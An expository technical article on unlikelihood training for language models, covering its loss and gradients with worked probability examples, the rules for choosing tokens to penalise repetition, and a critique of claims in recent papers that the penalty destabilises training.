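# Unlikelihood training against words, phrases and continuations chosen in advance

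## Language-model training and the idea of penalising chosen outputs

Unlikelihood training makes a language model less likely to produce outputs that its developers do not want. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Ordinary training raises the probability of the words that people actually wrote. Unlikelihood training does this too, but also penalises specific words that would be wrong at a given point. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the method as a remedy for repetitive text in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2020 under the title *Neural Text Generation With Unlikelihood Training*. Researchers have since tried it on other faults, including malformed output in formal notations and failed steps in mathematics. Developers often decide what counts as unwanted before training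 begins, which limits the outputs that the penalty can affect.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The song has verses in French, Spanish and" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

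| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.0 | 0.502 |
| Italian | 1.5 | 0.304 |
| German | 1.0 | 0.185 |
| bicycle | −2.0 | 0.009 |

Likelihood training goes through human-written text one position at a time and adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. If the writer put "Italian" here, and the model gave it a probability of 0.304, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is −log 0.304, or about 1.19. The loss would be zero if the model had given "Italian" a probability of one. Programmers usually call this loss cross-entropy; *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) traces it through the code of nanoGPT, where a single line computes it from the logits. The later stages of training mostly keep the same objective. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) explains that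 pretraining on general text, midtraining on curated text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers all minimise this loss and differ only in their data.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

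Generating text also requires a method for choosing tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so here it writes "Spanish". Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. If the most probable token after "Spanish" has probability 0.3 and the most probable after "Italian" has 0.6, the text with "Italian" has the higher total, about 0.18 compared with 0.15. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Italian" comes up about three times in ten. Two common variants limit the choices before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling would drop only "bicycle".

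### What likelihood training leaves out

The most probable token in the example is a mistake, since the sentence has already named Spanish, but likelihood training cannot single it out. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) formalises the training target as 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. "German", which another writer could easily have chosen, therefore gets the same 0 as "Spanish" and "bicycle". Training pushes all three down in proportion to their current probabilities, so it pushes "Spanish" down hardest. It would push a good alternative down just as hard if that word were equally probable.

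The ordinary likelihood loss does not distinguish one wrong token from another, and how much this matters depends on the fault. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, trained a model to translate English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and paired it with an automaton, a program that reads the output token by token and rejects any token that breaks the notation's rules. With only 600 training examples, ordinary training cut the probability on rejected tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of the run. Likelihood training can evidently greatly reduce some faults without singling them out, presumably because a correct example never contains a rejected token.

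Repetition is a harder case, because people repeat words all the time. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of next words had already appeared in the preceding 128. Their model's top prediction was such a repeat 62% of the time. The excess was much larger when the model had to continue its own text. Given the opening of an article, it repeated on average 43% of its n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation began as a list of languages and ended by repeating "Portuguese" dozens of times, and another looped on "We're going to crash". The model's top predictions across a held-out set also used only about 11,600 different tokens, while the human text used 18,900.

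The model was respectable by the usual measure, with a test perplexity of 25.64, close to the 24.92 of a leading system of the time. Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective for two reasons. First, likelihood training optimises the probability of the correct token and places little weight on which token ranks first, whereas greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. Second, likelihood training uses only human-written text, so the loss does not include the small errors that build up when the model continues from its own output.

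They acknowledged that the network's architecture, the nature of human language and the reliance on fixed collections of text might also contribute. They argued against the objective on the grounds that changing it reduces repetition. This is good evidence that a different objective can treat the problem, but weaker evidence that the old one caused it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found that pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the computing resources it needs, also contributes. After pruning and fine-tuning, the share of greedy outputs dominated by a repeated phrase rose from 26.6% to about 63%.

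The 43% figure dates from 2019 and describes a small model, so it would be wrong to quote it for current systems. Lee and colleagues measured 26.6% on an unpruned Llama model, but this is not an updated version of the same figure because they counted whole outputs rather than n-grams. The problem is now smaller but persists. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) observed fewer loops in larger models but still found them in compressed models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

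### Three ways to fix the unwanted outputs in advance

Unlikelihood training uses a candidate set for a given position, containing one or more tokens whose probability should go down. Each of these negative candidates adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability that the model gives the token, so training lowers the penalty by lowering p. Welleck and colleagues mention a similar technique, negative training, with which Tianxing He and James Glass tried in 2019 to rid dialogue models of generic and malicious replies.

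A set counts as fixed if it is fully specified before the first training update. It can be specified by a literal list, a rule or a dataset, and the distinction matters because the three fail in different ways.

A literal list names the tokens to penalise. A company that wanted a customer-service model never to swear could choose fifty words and use them as negative candidates throughout training. The penalty would apply to a listed word in any context, whether it appeared in a quotation from a court record or in an insult.

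A rule can select different tokens in different texts and still be fixed, as long as nobody revises it during training. The basic rule in Welleck and colleagues' work penalises every token that has already occurred in the text, except the correct next token. In the sentence about the song, the penalised tokens are "French", "Spanish", "verses" and the other earlier words. Zhang's automaton is a more elaborate rule of this kind. At each position, Zhang took the 32 tokens that the model currently ranked highest and penalised those that the automaton rejected. The penalised tokens depended on the text and the state of the model, but the grammar behind the test stayed the same throughout training.

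The outputs to penalise can come from a dataset of whole continuations, each stored with the context that makes it bad. For example, "I have never owned a pet" contradicts an earlier "I have two dogs", though every word in it is harmless and the sentence would be fine elsewhere. Banning its words would not make sense, and a simple check for repeated tokens would not detect the contradiction, so somebody has to collect or construct examples. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain form of a question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. Each negated question can be paired with the old answer ("Madrid") to make a negative example, and unlikelihood training on such pairs was one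 of the baselines in the paper's comparison.

A method can use both a rule and a dataset. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics problems that its main training would not use, and searched the answers for any segment that appeared at least three times. They saved up to 256 tokens of the third occurrence, along with the problem and everything the model had written before it. Training later replayed these saved cases and penalised each repeated segment only when it followed its original context. The rule selected the examples, but the dataset was complete before training started and contained no loops that the search had not found.

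### Changing the probabilities and blocking the words

Unlikelihood training changes the model itself, making the unwanted token less probable under any decoding method. Blocking leaves the model unchanged and forbids the token during generation, for instance by setting its probability to zero. Blocking can therefore guarantee that an exact string never appears, while training only makes it less likely.

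Zhang trained one version of the parser with rejected tokens masked out of the loss. Without its mask, that model still put 3% to 4% of its probability on rejected tokens, against roughly 0.04% after unlikelihood training, because it had not been trained to avoid them. But a mask during decoding made the training penalty largely redundant. With 600 examples, the penalty then brought no improvement in test scores averaged over five runs.

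Guaranteeing that an output never appears does harm when that output is sometimes right. A common form of blocking forbids any n-gram that has already appeared, which also removes the repetitions a human writer would make. Weidmann and colleagues found that such blocking lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by nearly a full point on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and by more than ten percentage points on benchmarks of knowledge and school mathematics. Their own method avoided those losses by penalising a token only when it would extend a passage already present in the text. It also needs no access to training, which unlikelihood training requires, and this may decide the choice for someone running a model that another organisation built.

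### The method in 2026

In 2026 research, unlikelihood training appears mostly as a baseline or as one term in a larger objective. Lee and colleagues used it as one of four baselines for repairing pruned models, and it reduced repetition in one Llama model but slightly increased it in another. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), lists it among the remedies for repetition but holds that such penalties do not by themselves correct the skewed probabilities that likelihood training produces. He and colleagues combined it with a separate term that teaches a model when to stop reasoning. Researchers who use it as a component tend to limit its effect. *Pivot-SD* (2026) applies it only at selected tokens of failed answers, since these answers may contain correct algebra, and *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*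 (2026) restricts it to high-probability tokens in unsatisfactory answers. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives it a deliberately small weight. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) did without a prepared set of bad continuations. During training, their model writes itself an instruction to reason badly, and the penalty applies only to tokens that this instruction makes more probable. They were concerned that penalising every token in a flawed answer would also penalise punctuation and ordinary grammar, which good answers need too.

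## The unlikelihood loss and what one update does to the other words

Most of the 2026 papers that still use unlikelihood training give the penalty a small weight or confine it to a few tokens. The effect of a single update on the probabilities helps explain why. Because the probabilities add up to one, any probability that a penalised word loses goes to other words, and the form of the loss function determines which ones.

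### The loss and its two weights

As before, a negative candidate c with probability p_c adds a penalty of

−log(1 − p_c)

A candidate with probability 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.99 adds 4.6. As p_c approaches one, the loss grows without limit. When a position has several candidates, Welleck and colleagues add up their penalties, multiply the total by the mixing weight α, and add this to the ordinary likelihood loss on the correct next token x:

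loss = −log p_x − α · Σ log(1 − p_c)

Suppose the writer's next word was "use" and the only negative candidate is "utilise". The model gives "use" a probability of 0.30 and "utilise" a probability of 0.50. The likelihood term is 1.20 and the penalty is 0.69, so with α = 1 the loss is about 1.90. Moving probability from "utilise" to "use" reduces both terms.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives each candidate its own weight, β, so its penalty becomes −β · log(1 − p_c). The original loss is the special case in which β is always 1. A company could use different weights to penalise slurs more heavily than jargon on the same list. Li and colleagues used these weights to penalise words that a dialogue model overuses. If a word makes up a share m of the model's recent output and a share h of human text, its β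 is m · log(m/h) when m is larger than h, and the word gets no penalty otherwise. A word at 3% of the model's output and 2% of human text would have a β of about 0.012.

Such small values of β need a large α to have much effect, and in that experiment the researchers tried values of α from 1 to 1,000. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* uses an α of 0.0001, but applies the penalty to every token of thousands of wrong answers, so α can't be compared between papers without checking what it multiplies. Within one setup, the effect changes fairly smoothly with α. When Li and colleagues penalised repetition on ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions, raising α gradually reduced the repetition, and only very high values made perplexity worse.

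### Penalties on human text and on the model's own text

Token-level unlikelihood applies the penalty during training on human-written text. Each position has a correct next token and a set of candidate tokens to penalize, so the likelihood and unlikelihood terms both apply. The penalty adds little computation because training already calculates the probabilities it needs. However, like likelihood training, this method doesn't cover the contexts that arise when the model continues its own text.

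Sequence-level unlikelihood uses those contexts. Welleck and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article, had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding, and searched the result for repeated phrases. Each token in a repeated phrase became the only negative candidate for its position. This loss has no likelihood term because nobody has written a correct continuation of the model's own text.

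Training on the penalty alone could ruin the model's general predictions, so each update had an even chance of using either the sequence-level penalty or the token-level loss from the earlier training. How often the penalty is used therefore helps set its overall strength, as α does on human text. Generating text during training is slow, but this stage took only 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 in the main training.

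### The gradient for one candidate

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers it and a negative gradient raises it.

For a single candidate the derivation takes two steps. First, the penalty rises at a rate of 1/(1 − p_c) as p_c rises. Second, the softmax function determines how p_c responds to the logits. Raising the candidate's own logit raises p_c at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c), while raising the logit of some other token j lowers p_c at a rate of p_c · p_j. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient:

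- at the candidate, p_c
- at every other token j, −p_j · p_c/(1 − p_c)

An update therefore lowers the candidate's logit and raises all the others. In the second expression, the fraction p_j/(1 − p_c) is token j's share of the probability not assigned to the candidate. So the update subtracts p_c from the candidate's logit and distributes the same amount among the other tokens' logits according to these shares.

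Ordinary likelihood training already lowers the candidate's logit at positions where another word is correct, because the likelihood loss also has a gradient of p_c there. Adding the penalty raises this gradient to (1 + α)p_c, which doubles it when α = 1. On text that the model generated, there is no likelihood term, so only the penalty lowers the candidate's logit.

Reversing ordinary training by minimising log p_c directly would also make the candidate less probable, but the gradient at its logit would be 1 − p_c.

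| Probability of the candidate | Downward push from −log(1 − p_c) | Downward push from minimising log p_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Minimising log p_c has little effect on an unwanted word when the model gives it a high probability, and pushes hardest when that probability is already close to zero. Because log p_c has no lower limit, the push never stops, and training can go on distorting the model long after the word has become too unlikely to matter. The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on unwanted words that the model is likely to produce, and has little effect on them once they become unlikely.

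The disadvantage is that a word's probability falls slowly once it is small. If an update changed only the logits, the candidate's probability would shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so reaching 0.001 would take about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.01. Even 0.001 is not negligible for a banned word, because a word with that probability at every position would appear in about 63% of sampled texts 1,000 tokens long.

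### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary is continuing "Visitors may" in a text about a building's side entrance, and a style guide bans "utilise". The table below shows the effect of the penalty without a likelihood term. Each step subtracts the gradient from the logits once. This is a far larger change than a real update would make, but it makes the pattern visible.

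| Word | Probability before | First change to the logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilise | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.324 | 0.172 |
| use | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.433 | 0.574 |
| employ | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.186 | 0.200 |
| banana | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.056 | 0.054 |

In the first step the probability of "utilise" falls by about 0.176, and 76% of that goes to "use". The update lowers the logit of "utilise" and raises the logits of the other three words, with larger increases for more probable words. If it had only lowered the logit of "utilise", the other words would have gained in proportion to their probabilities, and "use" would have received 60%. "Use" starts twice as probable as "employ" and ends the first step 2.3 times as probable. By the third step the probability of "banana" has started to fall again, though the loss doesn't penalise it.

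The penalty thus keeps the remaining words in their existing order and strengthens the most likely one. Suppressing a word does not bring nonsense to the top, but the outcome depends on the next most likely word. In the style guide example, that word is "use", which is an acceptable replacement. If the penalised word were an insult, the next could easily be another insult, and the model would then paraphrase what it was supposed to avoid.

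On human text, the likelihood term changes the update. Suppose the writer's word was "use" and α = 1. The likelihood term pushes the logits of "employ" and "banana" down by exactly as much as the penalty pushes them up, so they do not move. The logit of "use" rises by 1 and that of "utilise" falls by 1, so one step brings the probability of "use" to 0.680 and that of "utilise" to 0.153.

The exact cancellation occurs because "utilise" started at 0.5. Welleck and colleagues point out that with α = 1, the logits of the other tokens, those neither correct nor penalised, rise only when the candidate's probability is above 0.5. For any α, the threshold is 1/(1 + α), so with α = 0.25 it is 0.8. On human text, a modest α therefore mostly sends the probability to the correct word. Generated text has no correct word, so the pattern in the table applies in full.

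A real network cannot adjust each logit separately. It computes each logit as the dot product of a context vector and a token vector, so the logits of tokens with similar vectors tend to move together. If "use" and "utilise" have similar vectors, an update that lowers the logit of one by changing the context vector will tend to lower the other as well. The gradient on the logits shows how the loss would shift probability between words, but the actual change also depends on what the network has learned about those words.

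### Interference between candidates

With two or more candidates at one position, each candidate's penalty raises the logits of all other tokens, including the other candidates. The gradient at a candidate k becomes

p_k · (1 − Σ p_c/(1 − p_c))

where the sum runs over the other candidates. If that sum is greater than one, the gradient is negative and the update raises the logit of a word that it was supposed to lower.

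An update can make a penalised word more likely when another penalised word has a much higher probability. For example, suppose two penalised candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gradient at the second is 0.1 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.05. If a single unpenalised word holds the remaining 0.3, one unit step raises the second candidate's probability from 0.100 to 0.111.

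Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that unlikelihood training does not reliably suppress wrongly repeated tokens. They also argue that it promotes irrelevant tokens, meaning all those in the vocabulary that are neither the correct token at that position nor wrong repetitions, and that these may then become repetitions themselves.

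Both criticisms are correct about the penalty by itself, but the first effect needs fairly unusual conditions. The sum cannot exceed one unless the other candidates hold more than half of the probability. Even then, it can stay below one if they share that probability evenly. For example, ten other candidates at 0.09 each hold 90% of the probability, but their sum is only 0.99. The reversal happens mainly when one candidate dominates.

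On human text, the likelihood term makes it even rarer for a candidate's logit to rise, because it pushes down every token except the correct one. With α = 1, the sum must now exceed two, which requires the other candidates to hold more than two thirds of all the probability between them. In the example, the second candidate's gradient changes from −0.05 to +0.05, so its logit falls instead of rising.

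The effect also tends to be temporary. The step that raised the second candidate also lowered the first from 0.6 to about 0.37, and once the first is below 0.5, the penalty lowers both. With repeated updates on the same context, the effect would therefore only delay the weaker candidate's suppression. It is less clear how much this delay matters in practice, because training rarely returns to exactly the same context.

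How developers build the set makes a large difference. Welleck and colleagues' rule for human text penalises every earlier token in passages up to 1,536 tokens long, so it produces many candidates at once. Even a short list of banned synonyms could be worse, because synonyms compete for the same positions. If a list contained both "utilise" and "leverage", a model that gave one a much higher probability might temporarily become more likely to write the other. The sequence-level penalty on repeated phrases avoids this problem because it has at most one candidate per position.

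A small change to the formula removes the reversal. Let S be the total probability of all the candidates, and penalise this total:

−log(1 − S)

Raising the logit of a candidate k raises S at a rate of p_k(1 − S), because k gains probability and the other candidates lose some. Raising the logit of a token j outside the set lowers S at a rate of p_j · S. As S rises, the penalty rises at a rate of 1/(1 − S). Multiplying the rates as before gives a gradient of p_k at each candidate and −p_j · S/(1 − S) at each token outside the set. Every candidate now gets the same downward push it would get if it were the only one. In the example, one step takes the second candidate from 0.100 to 0.088.

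The two versions differ because the model picks exactly one token, so the candidates are not independent events. The probability that the next token falls outside the set is 1 − S. Adding separate penalties gives −log[(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…], and that product would be the probability of avoiding the whole set if the candidates were independent. The two versions agree when there is only one candidate.

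Penalising the total still raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, so it answers only half of the objection. Jiang and colleagues propose a different loss that answers both halves, by comparing each penalised token directly with the correct one:

log(1 + Σ exp(penalised logit − correct logit))

Irrelevant tokens do not appear in this formula, so their logits have zero gradient. If "use" were correct and "utilise" penalised, a unit step would raise the logit of "use" by 0.625, lower that of "utilise" by the same amount, and leave those of "employ" and "banana" unchanged. The comparison requires a correct token, which human text provides at every position but model-generated text does not, so this loss cannot directly replace the sequence-level penalty.

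### Claims that the penalty destabilises training

Two of the 2026 papers warn that the unlikelihood loss can make training unstable. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* derives the same gradient at the other tokens, −p_j · p_c/(1 − p_c), and singles out the factor p_c/(1 − p_c), which is 99 when p_c is 0.99. The paper concludes that the gradients on all the other logits then become about a hundred times larger than in ordinary training, and tend to infinity as p_c approaches one. It predicts that with α = 1 these gradients could make the model forget what it had learned or cause training to diverge. Pei and colleagues warn of exploding losses and gradients on tokens to which the model gives high probability, such as punctuation.

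They are right that the loss diverges, but its gradient on the logits stays bounded. The factor of 99 multiplies p_j, and when the candidate has a probability of 0.99, all the other tokens share only 0.01, so the gradient on any one of them is at most 99 × 0.01, or 0.99, in size. In general, p_j is at most 1 − p_c, so the gradient at token j is at most p_c in size, and p_c is at most one. The gradient of the ordinary likelihood loss on each logit is also at most one in size.

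The claim of a hundredfold increase holds in relative terms. A token with a probability of 0.001 receives an upward push of 0.099, whereas a likelihood update towards another word would push it down by 0.001. But both numbers are small, and the upward pushes on all tokens except the penalized one add up to only 0.99.

Pei and colleagues' own derivation also gives a bounded gradient. Their method multiplies each token's penalty by a weight between zero and one, and they find in their appendix that the gradient at the penalised token is this weight times p_c, which rises steadily to a maximum.

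The bound still holds with several candidates, because their combined effect on any one logit cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also overlook this when they say that a candidate's gradient can go down to minus infinity, since it cannot go below −1.

A diverging loss can still break a program because computers store probabilities with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 0.999 rounds to 1, so 1 − p_c becomes zero and its logarithm is infinite. Programmers can calculate this step at higher precision or stop 1 − p_c from falling below a small minimum. But a fixed minimum makes the gradient zero for any candidate whose 1 − p_c would fall below it, so the model's most confident errors receive no correction.

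Pei and colleagues' other concern, that penalising whole wrong answers also penalises harmless tokens, is better supported. It does not depend on infinite gradients, only on the penalty pushing hardest on the tokens that the model is most confident about. If the model gives a comma a probability of 0.99, the penalty pushes its logit down by 0.99. A good example containing the same comma pushes it up by only 0.01, because the comma's probability is already close to 1. The likelihood term therefore offsets little of the damage until that probability has fallen.

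Suppose that, in a certain context, a comma is correct as often as it appears in penalised text. The loss for that comma is −log p − α · log(1 − p), where α is the penalty weight, and it is lowest when p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, training would lower the comma's probability to 0.5, and the model would omit it half the time. With α = 0.0001, the probability would settle at 0.9999. This is a good reason to choose a tiny weight when penalising whole answers, even though the gradients never explode. The reason does not apply when penalising a word that is wrong wherever it occurs, because no good example then raises that word's probability.

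*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning* makes the problem worse by penalising the 50,000 wrong answers with the lowest perplexity, which are the ones whose tokens the model gave the highest probability on average. Pei and colleagues instead reshaped the loss so that it pushes less as a token's probability approaches one.

Experiments suggest that stronger penalties do harm, but the evidence is limited. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning* tested three values of α on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

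| Weight α | Correct on AIME 2024 | Correct on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| 0.0001 | 35.4% | 26.7% |
| 0.0003 | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 0.0005 | 30.2% | 24.8% |

The two larger weights did worse on both competitions, but the middle one did worst, whereas an instability that grew steadily with the weight would have hurt the largest most. Differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. The largest weight tested was 0.0005, far below the α of 1 at which the paper predicts a collapse. The smallest weight avoided the damage, but it scored almost the same as no penalty at this stage.

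Jiang and colleagues found a clearer failure while fine-tuning the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained most of their models with a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00001. At that rate, models trained with sequence-level unlikelihood produced ungrammatical strings that repeated words such as "chin" or "blind" many times in a row, so they had to reduce the rate to a tenth. Their own loss caused no such problem at ten times the original rate.

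They found that the model trained with the sequence-level penalty became less sure of its predictions later in a text, where the chosen token was barely more probable than the alternatives. This fits the gradient, because on generated text the penalty takes probability from the token the model wrote and spreads it over all the others, with no correct token to receive it. Welleck and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with the same kind of penalty without harming its perplexity, so the failure is avoidable. But perplexity on human text is a weak test for this failure, because the garbled passages appeared only when the model continued its own writing.

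## How sets for repetition, copying and overused words are built

The rules that select negative candidates also depend on whether the text is human-written or the model's own. Repetition requires a rule rather than a list of words because any word can be an unwanted repeat in the wrong place. Between them, Welleck and colleagues and Li and colleagues introduced rules for four faults: reusing earlier words, repeating whole phrases, copying phrases from the prompt, and overusing common words.

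### Every earlier word

For human text, Welleck and colleagues' rule collects every distinct token that has occurred so far in the passage, except the one the writer used next. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", with each word as one token, the distinct tokens before the second "cat" are "the", "cat", "sat", "on", "mat" and "and". Removing "cat" leaves the set {the, sat, on, mat, and}. The last column of the table shows what a rule against repeated two-word phrases would penalise if a model had written the same sentence.

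| Position | Word | Every earlier word except the true next one | Words in a repeated two-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | – | – |
| 2 | cat | the | – |
| 3 | sat | the, cat | – |
| 4 | on | the, cat, sat | – |
| 5 | the | cat, sat, on | – |
| 6 | mat | the, cat, sat, on | – |
| 7 | and | the, cat, sat, on, mat | – |
| 8 | the | cat, sat, on, mat, and | the |
| 9 | cat | the, sat, on, mat, and | cat |
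| 10 | slept | the, cat, sat, on, mat, and | – |

The earlier-word rule produces 34 penalties from these ten words. It needs no labels and very little computation. It also discourages common words, because a word such as "the" occurs early in almost every passage and is then penalized wherever the writer chose a different word.

Many of these candidates would not be mistakes. After "the cat sat on the mat and the", another writer could have continued with "mat slid away". The resulting bias is easy to calculate for a single word. Suppose that people write "the" in a fraction q of similar contexts, and that "the" is the only candidate in the rest. If the model gives "the" a probability of p, the part of the average loss that depends on p is

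−q log p − (1 + α)(1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q/(q + (1 + α)(1 − q)). Likelihood training alone would give p = q. With α = 1, a word that people use half the time gets a probability of one third, and a word that they use one time in ten gets about 0.05. The rule therefore trains the model to underuse words that tend to recur, including names and technical terms that have to be repeated for clarity.

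The damage would be worse if the rule did not exempt the correct token. In unlikelihood training on human text, this exemption keeps a word out of the set at any position where the writer used it. Many text generators offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. It has no such exemption, because there is no correct token during generation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes the side effects of raising this penalty to 1.30 on one model. In 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, the output ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus", because the model had already used the standard wording. A larger model showed no such damage in the programming tests.

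### Phrases that the model repeats

A more serious gap in the earlier-word rule is that human text hardly ever contains a loop. Once a model has written "We're going to crash" three times, the context is unlike anything in its training data, so a penalty applied to human text can only indirectly affect what the model writes next.

Loops also reinforce themselves. Lee and colleagues gave a model repeated copies of the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities rose rapidly, then levelled off with the model almost certain to continue the pattern. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found the same rise in both naturally occurring loops and repetition induced by the prompt. The unlikelihood loss penalizes such confident predictions most heavily, but only if training reaches the loop.

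In Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level procedure, the model writes 100-token continuations, and training searches them for repeated phrases. The procedure cuts each 1,536-token training passage into 30 openings of 50 tokens for the model to continue, and discards the remainder. Only tokens in a repeated phrase add to the loss. The model writes new continuations each time, so the candidates change as it improves, but the test for a repeated phrase stays the same. About half of the 1,500 updates apply the repeated-phrase penalty, and the others use the loss from the main training, which can be the likelihood loss with or without the earlier-word penalty. When Welleck and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 on a single graphics processor, they used smaller batches and raised the number of updates to 10,000 to keep the total amount of text comparable.

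If the model had written the sentence about the cat, the result would depend on n. With n = 2, "the cat" occurs twice, so the third "the" and the second "cat" each become the only candidate at their positions. With n = 4, the sentence contains seven four-word sequences, all different, and the rule penalises nothing. (The formula printed in the paper does not actually select sequences of n tokens, so a programmer should follow the description in words.)

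At the second "cat", this rule penalises "cat" itself, the one earlier word that the rule for human text exempts. The rules differ because the next word in human text is correct by definition, so only the alternatives are suspect, whereas the next word in generated text may itself be an error.

The repeated-phrase rule penalises the whole phrase, including its first word. When the model wrote the third "the", it had not yet repeated any two-word phrase, and "the" is an ordinary word to write after "and". The rule can penalise this "the" only because it searches the continuation after it is finished. Blocking during generation would allow "the" and forbid only "cat", because the next word is not yet known when "the" is written. The penalty can therefore steer the model away from a loop before it begins, but it also discourages some harmless opening words.

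A small n catches phrases that any writer would repeat, such as "of the", and a large n misses short loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes a fault in which a model continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for several items. In "4. Paris 5. Paris 6. Paris", every run of four tokens contains a different number, so a rule with n = 4 finds no repetition. A rule with n = 2 would catch the repeated full stop followed by "Paris".

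Welleck and colleagues found a related pattern that they call structural repetition, where a sentence's frame stays the same but its details change. Their model wrote "On February 3, 2012, he was named to" an all-star team, then began another sentence the same way with February 5. A rule that flags repeated four-token sequences catches "2012, he was" but not the changed date. It would also flag this repetition if the player really had won two awards that week.

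Exact matching may matter less in training than one would expect. Welleck and colleagues also penalised a random tenth of the generated tokens, which reduced repetition too, though less than the n-gram rule did. One likely reason is that most tokens in a heavily looping continuation belong to the loop. During generation, the choice of token seems to matter more. Weidmann and colleagues compared their method, which checks for passages about to repeat, with a placebo that intervened to the same extent without checking. The placebo did not reduce looping.

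### Scoring whole continuations

A classifier might rate a paragraph as toxic without identifying the words responsible, which would leave no obvious tokens to penalize. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, proposed reinforcement learning for faults like this that are easier to score than to locate. They tested it on repetition, where they could compare it with the usual rule for choosing tokens to penalize.

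Each continuation gets a reward of 1 minus its seq-rep-4, the share of its four-token sequences that duplicate an earlier one. The sentence about the cat has no duplicates, so its reward is 1. In "the cat sat and the cat sat and the cat", three of the seven sequences are duplicates, so its reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. The method then subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward. In a batch of just these two continuations, the results would be +0.21 and −0.21. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first continuation and lowers the probability of every token in the second.

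This removes the need for a candidate set, but it also penalises the opening "the cat sat", which wasn't a repetition when the model wrote it. A negative score makes training minimise log p, which has little effect where loops are strongest. The unlikelihood penalty has its largest effect there, which may be one reason to combine the two.

The full method alternates between likelihood training, the sequence-level penalty and the reward over 5,000 updates. In the main version, half of the updates use likelihood, a quarter use the penalty and a quarter use the reward. Lagutin and colleagues also tried two ways of rewarding tokens separately, one based on whether the current n-gram was new and the other on whether it would occur again later. Neither worked as well as one reward for the whole continuation. Generating continuations by sampling instead of greedy decoding also gave worse results,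 perhaps because sampling produces fewer loops to learn from.

### Loops saved before training

Generating text throughout training is slow, so a developer can collect the loops once and replay them. He and colleagues saved the third occurrence of each repeated segment along with everything before it, keeping at most one segment per answer. They also removed any end-of-text tokens from the segments, presumably because penalising these would teach the model not to stop. They limited segments to 256 tokens, but the replayed segments averaged 33 tokens and none exceeded 120. Each update combined 16 replayed segments with 32 newly generated answers. At the first update, they set the penalty's weight so that the penalty's gradient was as large as that of the rest of the loss, and then kept the weight fixed.

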